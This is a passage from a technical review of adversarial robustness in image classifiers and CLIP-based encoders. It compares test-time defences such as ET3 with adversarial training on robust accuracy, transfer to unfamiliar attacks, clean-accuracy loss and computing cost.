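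But the same sensitivity also makes a model easy to attack. CLIP without any fine-tuning gives the best result in this table, which suggests that the attack was too weak for a reliable ranking of the combinations. Attacking the fine-tuned models and TTC together would be a much better test. Xing and colleagues consider hedge defence the closest relative of TTC, and direct attacks eliminated its apparent gains. The 2-point gains for TeCoA and PMG-AFT could easily disappear in the same way. *R-TPT* (2025) also reports that its prompt adjustment makes models with training-time defences more robust.

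The best evidence for a real gain comes from ET3, the energy-guided method. ET3 computes a score called the energy from the image's similarity to a list of class names, then takes two gradient steps on the image to lower that score. This strengthens features of the classes the image resembles. ET3 limits the l2 length of the total change, usually to 5. An attack that changes every colour value in a 224 × 224 image by 4/255 has an l2 length of about 6.1, so ET3 can change the image nearly as much as the attacker can.

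On 14 datasets, ET3 raised robust accuracy from 32.9% to 41.4% for a large TeCoA model and from 32.8% to 39.1% for a large FARE model, both trained at 4/255. The attack was APGD with two losses at 4/255, computed without ET3. Limiting ET3 to the attacker's l-infinity budget reduced the TeCoA model's gain only from 8.6 to 6.6 points. A smaller TeCoA model trained at 1/255 gained only 2.9 points, from 8.3% to 11.1%.

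ET3 was also tested against an attack that took the defence into account, AutoAttack combined with BPDA at 4/255. The test used LLaVA, a system that encodes an image with CLIP and then describes it or answers questions about it. The scores are averages over two captioning and two question-answering tasks.

| Encoder in LLaVA | Budget in fine-tuning | No ET3 | ET3, attack ignores it | ET3, attack accounts for it |
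|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | none | 0.9 | 16.7 | 4.5 |
| TeCoA | 2/255 | 18.3 | 30.9 | 25.5 |
| FARE | 2/255 | 17.6 | 28.9 | 25.0 |
| TeCoA | 4/255 | 19.7 | 30.9 | 28.6 |
| FARE | 4/255 | 24.1 | 32.8 | 31.0 |

The defence-aware attack removed more than three quarters of the gain with ordinary CLIP, while the robust encoders kept 57% to 79% of their gain, or 7 to 9 points. ET3 may amplify whatever the encoder detects, which would explain the difference, because an attack can't easily replace the features a robust encoder detects.

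The remaining gain is probably overestimated. On one captioning task, with the FARE encoder trained at 4/255, the defence-aware attack left a slightly higher score than the ordinary attack (39.9 against 39.5), so it could have been stronger. Counting the lower score from the two attacks on each example would reduce the gain. The test also used only 200 examples across the four tasks, and all the encoders received the same tasks, so their similar gains are not four independent confirmations.

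## Other attacks, clean accuracy and computing cost

Most of the gains so far were measured against attacks with the same norm and budget used in training. An attacker may change the input in a different way, and making a model robust also lowers its clean accuracy and takes more computation. More than half of the gain from extra training images seems to carry over to unfamiliar attacks, and the extra images also raise clean accuracy. Test-time steps add computation to every prediction, and after enough predictions this adds up to more than the one-time computation for adversarial training.

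### Unfamiliar attacks and altered images

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *OODRobustBench*, tested 706 robust models in conditions that differed from training. (They are not the Li and colleagues who built ADBM.) In one set of tests, they kept the attack from training and changed the images. These came from four other datasets with the same classes, or had one of 15 faults, such as noise, blur or fog, at five levels of severity. In the other set, they kept the original images and used six new attacks. For models trained at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, these were:

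- an l-infinity attack at 12/255
- an l2 attack at 0.5
- two attacks that limit how different the image may look to a neural network
- an attack that changes the colours
- an attack that moves pixels slightly

The table compares TRADES with two models trained on extra images. Carmon and colleagues used photographs from the web, and Zekai Wang and colleagues (2023) used generated images. The attack at 8/255 is fast and gives results close to AutoAttack's.

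| Model | Clean | Altered images, no attack | Attack at 8/255 | Altered images, attack at 8/255 | Six new attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 84.9% | 66.5% | 52.6% | 31.6% | 26.5% |
| Carmon and colleagues | 89.6% | 71.5% | 59.8% | 36.7% | 31.1% |
| Zekai Wang and colleagues | 92.4% | 75.0% | 67.3% | 42.3% | 35.2% |

The model trained with generated images has higher robust accuracy than TRADES, by 14.7 points under the familiar attack, 10.7 points on altered images (about 73% of the gain under the familiar attack) and 8.7 points under the new attacks (59%). The training recipes also differ, so the generated images may not account for all of the improvement.

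When conditions change, the most robust CIFAR-10 model that Li and colleagues list loses 30.6 points of robustness, or 43% of what it had, and the least robust loses 18.3 points, or 42%. Both models therefore keep nearly the same share of their robustness, although Li and colleagues conclude from the difference in points that progress brings diminishing returns.

For many of the changes, a model's robust accuracy in new conditions rises almost linearly with its robust accuracy in familiar ones. Extra data and larger networks raise both, but they raise robust accuracy in new conditions little or no further than this trend predicts.

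Some models are far from the line. HAT lost 46 points of robust accuracy when the images contained Gaussian noise, compared with an average loss of 9. Another model, by Pang and colleagues, moved from 70th place to third because it kept 46.2% accuracy under the new attacks. It may really be resistant to them, or some of the attacks may not have worked properly on it.

Models trained against l2 attacks lost an average of 42 points under new attacks, compared with 18 for models trained against l-infinity attacks. Robustness within a norm was also a poor predictor of robustness against the four attacks that don't use a norm.

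None of the six attacks is a patch attack, in which the attacker can change a small area of the image by any amount. A patch of 20 × 20 pixels contains 1,200 colour values, so the change can reach an l1 size of 1,200 and an l2 size of about 35, far above the common ImageNet budgets of 75 and 2. Good results within those budgets therefore don't show that a model would resist a patch attack.

Attackers without access to the model succeed much less often. In *RobustBlack* (2024), AutoAttack succeeded 26% to 28% of the time against four robust ImageNet models, while two transfer attacks succeeded about 1% of the time or less. The model that did best under AutoAttack did worse than the next-best models against transfer attacks. It combines a robust network with an ordinary one, and perturbations computed on other ordinary networks can fool the ordinary part.

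### AdvXL: adversarial training on a billion images

*Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) is the largest test of whether robustness gains carry over to other norms. It trains a network with a billion weights using AdvXL, a method that reduces the computation needed for adversarial pretraining.

One way to reduce the computation needed for pretraining is to shrink the images. The network is a vision transformer, which cuts each image into squares. With squares of 16 × 16 pixels, a 224 × 224 image has 196 squares and a 112 × 112 image has 49, so pretraining on the smaller images takes about a quarter of the computation.

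The other way to reduce computation is to train with a weaker attack. Training with one attack step needs two pairs of forward and backward passes per image, one for the attack and one for updating the weights, while three steps need four.

A short second stage then uses full-size images and three attack steps. In a trial on ImageNet, this stage raised robust accuracy under 20-step PGD from 39.3% to 52.5%. Pretraining on full-size images took four times the computation and reached 54.5%. Using three attack steps instead of one during pretraining did not change the final result.

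Images from the web have captions instead of class labels. AdvXL turns the captions into embeddings with a fixed text encoder from a CLIP-style model. The attack alters an image so that it matches its caption less well, and the image encoder learns to match the two anyway.

The largest network trained on 5.12 billion samples from a set of about 1.3 billion images, so it saw each image about four times. All its attacks used the l-infinity norm. The table compares it with earlier models under AutoAttack.

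| Model | Clean | l-infinity, 4/255 | l2, 2 | l1, 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L, 224-pixel images | 77.0% | 57.7% | 47.0% | 22.2% |
| The same model, 320-pixel images | 78.2% | 59.4% | 56.2% | 33.8% |
| Swin-L | 78.9% | 59.6% | not reported | not reported |
| AdvXL | 83.9% | 71.0% | 70.4% | 46.7% |

AdvXL improved on the best earlier results by 11.4 points against l-infinity attacks, 14.2 against l2 and 12.9 against l1. The gain was no smaller for norms it was not trained on.

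Image size complicates comparisons in l2 and l1. Testing ConvNeXt-L on larger images added 9.2 points in l2 and 11.6 in l1, but only 1.7 in l-infinity. The larger images have twice as many colour values, and in l2 and l1 the attacker has to spread the same total budget over them. AdvXL's last training stage used 336-pixel images, and its tests probably did too. The comparison behind its reported l2 and l1 gains is still roughly fair, because the best earlier scores came from 320-pixel images.

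Only part of the improvement came from more data. In smaller experiments with the same network and number of training samples, replacing ImageNet with a version ten times as large added 1.4 points under PGD. Training three times as long on the larger set added another 2.2 points. The record network was also about five times the size of Swin-L and took 12 times the computation to train. Wang and colleagues estimate that it would have taken about 250 times as much without their shortcuts.

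AdvXL's 71.0% may well still be the highest published figure for ImageNet. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists 30 robust ImageNet models but not AdvXL, and the best of them, from 2024, has 62.12%. *Generalist++* (2025) uses much smaller networks and improves a ResNet-50's accuracy by 0.92 points under AutoAttack and 1.46 points on clean images. Other recent work uses existing models. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) tests AdvXL's image encoders in systems that also process text, and *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) uses older robust networks such as ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L.

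### What a correlation across perturbation types shows

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* also tested its fine-tuned backbones, which were trained only on l-infinity attacks, on clean images, common corruptions and attacks in the three norms. On two of the six datasets, the best configurations had over 80% accuracy in all five conditions.

To measure consistency across conditions, the study ranked the configurations by accuracy in each one and computed the Spearman correlation between every two rankings. This correlation is 1 if the rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. Its average over the ten pairs of conditions and six datasets was 0.795 for all 80 configurations, 0.714 for robust backbones and 0.871 for hybrid networks, which mix convolution and attention.

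The overall correlation means that a configuration that does better than others in one condition usually does so in the other conditions too. One test therefore gives a fair idea of how models would rank in another, which helps when choosing between them. The correlation doesn't show that accuracy stays high. If three models score 70%, 60% and 50% against l-infinity attacks and 20%, 15% and 10% against l1 attacks, the correlation is 1, although all three do badly against l1.

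Only three of the ten pairs compare one norm with another. The rest involve clean images or common faults, and the strongest correlation was between those two. The average therefore doesn't directly measure how well robustness carries over between norms.

The lower figure for robust backbones is weak evidence that they are less consistent. It comes from only ten configurations, five backbones with two losses each. The study averages the absolute values of the correlations, so even ten unrelated results would give about 0.27. A wide range of accuracy within a group also raises the correlation, because a network that has learned very little ranks low in every condition. The hybrids' average accuracies range from 16% to 63%, while those of the robust backbones range only from 26% to 55%.

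### The clean accuracy that robust models give up

Papers on adversarial training normally compare a model's clean accuracy with that of earlier robust models. This can make 85% on CIFAR-10 look good, although the best ordinary classifiers reach 99.5%. Bunzel instead compared 186 robust models with ordinary ones. The table gives the average difference in clean accuracy, in percentage points.

| Test | Best ordinary model | Median ordinary model | Same or similar architecture |
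|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity 8/255 | −12.0 | −11.4 | −7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, l2 0.5 | −7.7 | −7.1 | −3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, l-infinity 8/255 | −29.5 | −24.3 | −17.5 |
| ImageNet, l-infinity 4/255 | −17.9 | −9.5 | −8.5 |

The last column comes closest to measuring the clean accuracy lost to adversarial training itself, because the best ordinary models also have better designs and often far more training data. Bunzel also compares against models without extra data, but this filter seems unreliable, because the best ImageNet score is still 91.0% with it applied, from CoCa, a model trained on billions of images.

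For CIFAR-100, even the last column is probably too pessimistic. Where an architecture had no ordinary result, Bunzel used a similar network. The most robust CIFAR-100 model has 75.13% clean accuracy and a listed gap of 20.21 points, which implies a baseline of 95.34%. That is the substitute network's accuracy on CIFAR-10, a much easier task. A related ordinary network has 80.75% accuracy on CIFAR-100. For the ten models with an exact architecture match, the average gap is 14.0 points.

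More training data seems to reduce the loss of clean accuracy. In the comparison with TRADES above, clean accuracy rose from 84.9% to 92.4%, and robustness also rose. Bunzel finds that no robust ImageNet model in the list reaches 82.6%, the median clean accuracy of ordinary models. AdvXL would exceed that median with 83.9%, but it trained on about a thousand times as many images as ImageNet contains.

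### The cost of a prediction and the cost of training

A static model needs one forward pass to classify an image, and averaging over eight versions of the image needs eight. Hedge defence needs 41 passes, 21 forward and 20 backward, for its 20 gradient steps and the final classification. This count treats forward and backward passes as equally slow, which is a reasonable simplification because Croce and colleagues measured a 46-fold slowdown.

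Ordinary training takes two passes per image in each epoch. Ten-step adversarial training adds 20, for a total of 22. With 50,000 CIFAR-10 images and 100 epochs, ordinary training takes 10 million passes and adversarial training 110 million. The table adds the passes needed for the predictions, in millions.

| System | Training | After 1 million predictions | After 100 million predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
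| Adversarial training, static model | 110 | 111 | 210 |
| Ordinary training, eight versions | 10 | 18 | 810 |
| Ordinary training, hedge defence | 10 | 51 | 4,110 |

If the test-time system needs $c$ passes per prediction and adversarial training uses $K$ attack steps, the two cost the same after

$$n = \frac{2K \times \text{images} \times \text{epochs}}{c-1}$$

predictions. Here that is 100 million divided by 7, or about 14.3 million predictions, for averaging, and 2.5 million for hedge defence. Beyond those numbers, adversarial training is cheaper. A service that classifies a million images a day would get there in about two weeks with averaging and in less than three days with hedge defence.

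The threshold is higher for ImageNet. Training on its 1.28 million images for 300 epochs with three attack steps adds 2.3 billion passes, as many as averaging adds over 329 million predictions or hedge defence adds over 58 million.

If someone else has already pretrained the backbone, fine-tuning it for 50 epochs on the 6,922 training images of the cars dataset, with ten attack steps, adds only 6.9 million passes. The thresholds are then much lower, at about 1 million predictions for averaging and 173,000 for hedge defence.

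These figures compare only compute. An ordinary network with either test-time step is far easier to attack than an adversarially trained one, so it isn't a real substitute, even below the threshold where it uses less compute. The practical choice is whether to add a test-time step to a network that is already robust. Averaging over eight versions adds about 2 points of robust accuracy to such a network but takes seven extra passes per prediction. After 15.7 million predictions, the extra passes total 110 million, which is as much compute as a second adversarial training run. That compute could instead have gone towards a larger network or more images.

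Diffusion purifiers can need even more computation. *Test-time Adversarial Defense with Opposite Adversarial Path and High Attack Time Cost* (2024) uses 100 denoising steps per image, following DiffPure. If each step took as long as one pass through the classifier, adversarial training on CIFAR-10 would take less total computation after a million predictions.

How long a user waits also depends on whether the passes can run in parallel. A graphics processor can classify eight versions of an image at once, so averaging may add little delay. Hedge defence and diffusion purifiers have to finish each step before starting the next, so more processors can't shorten the wait for a single image.
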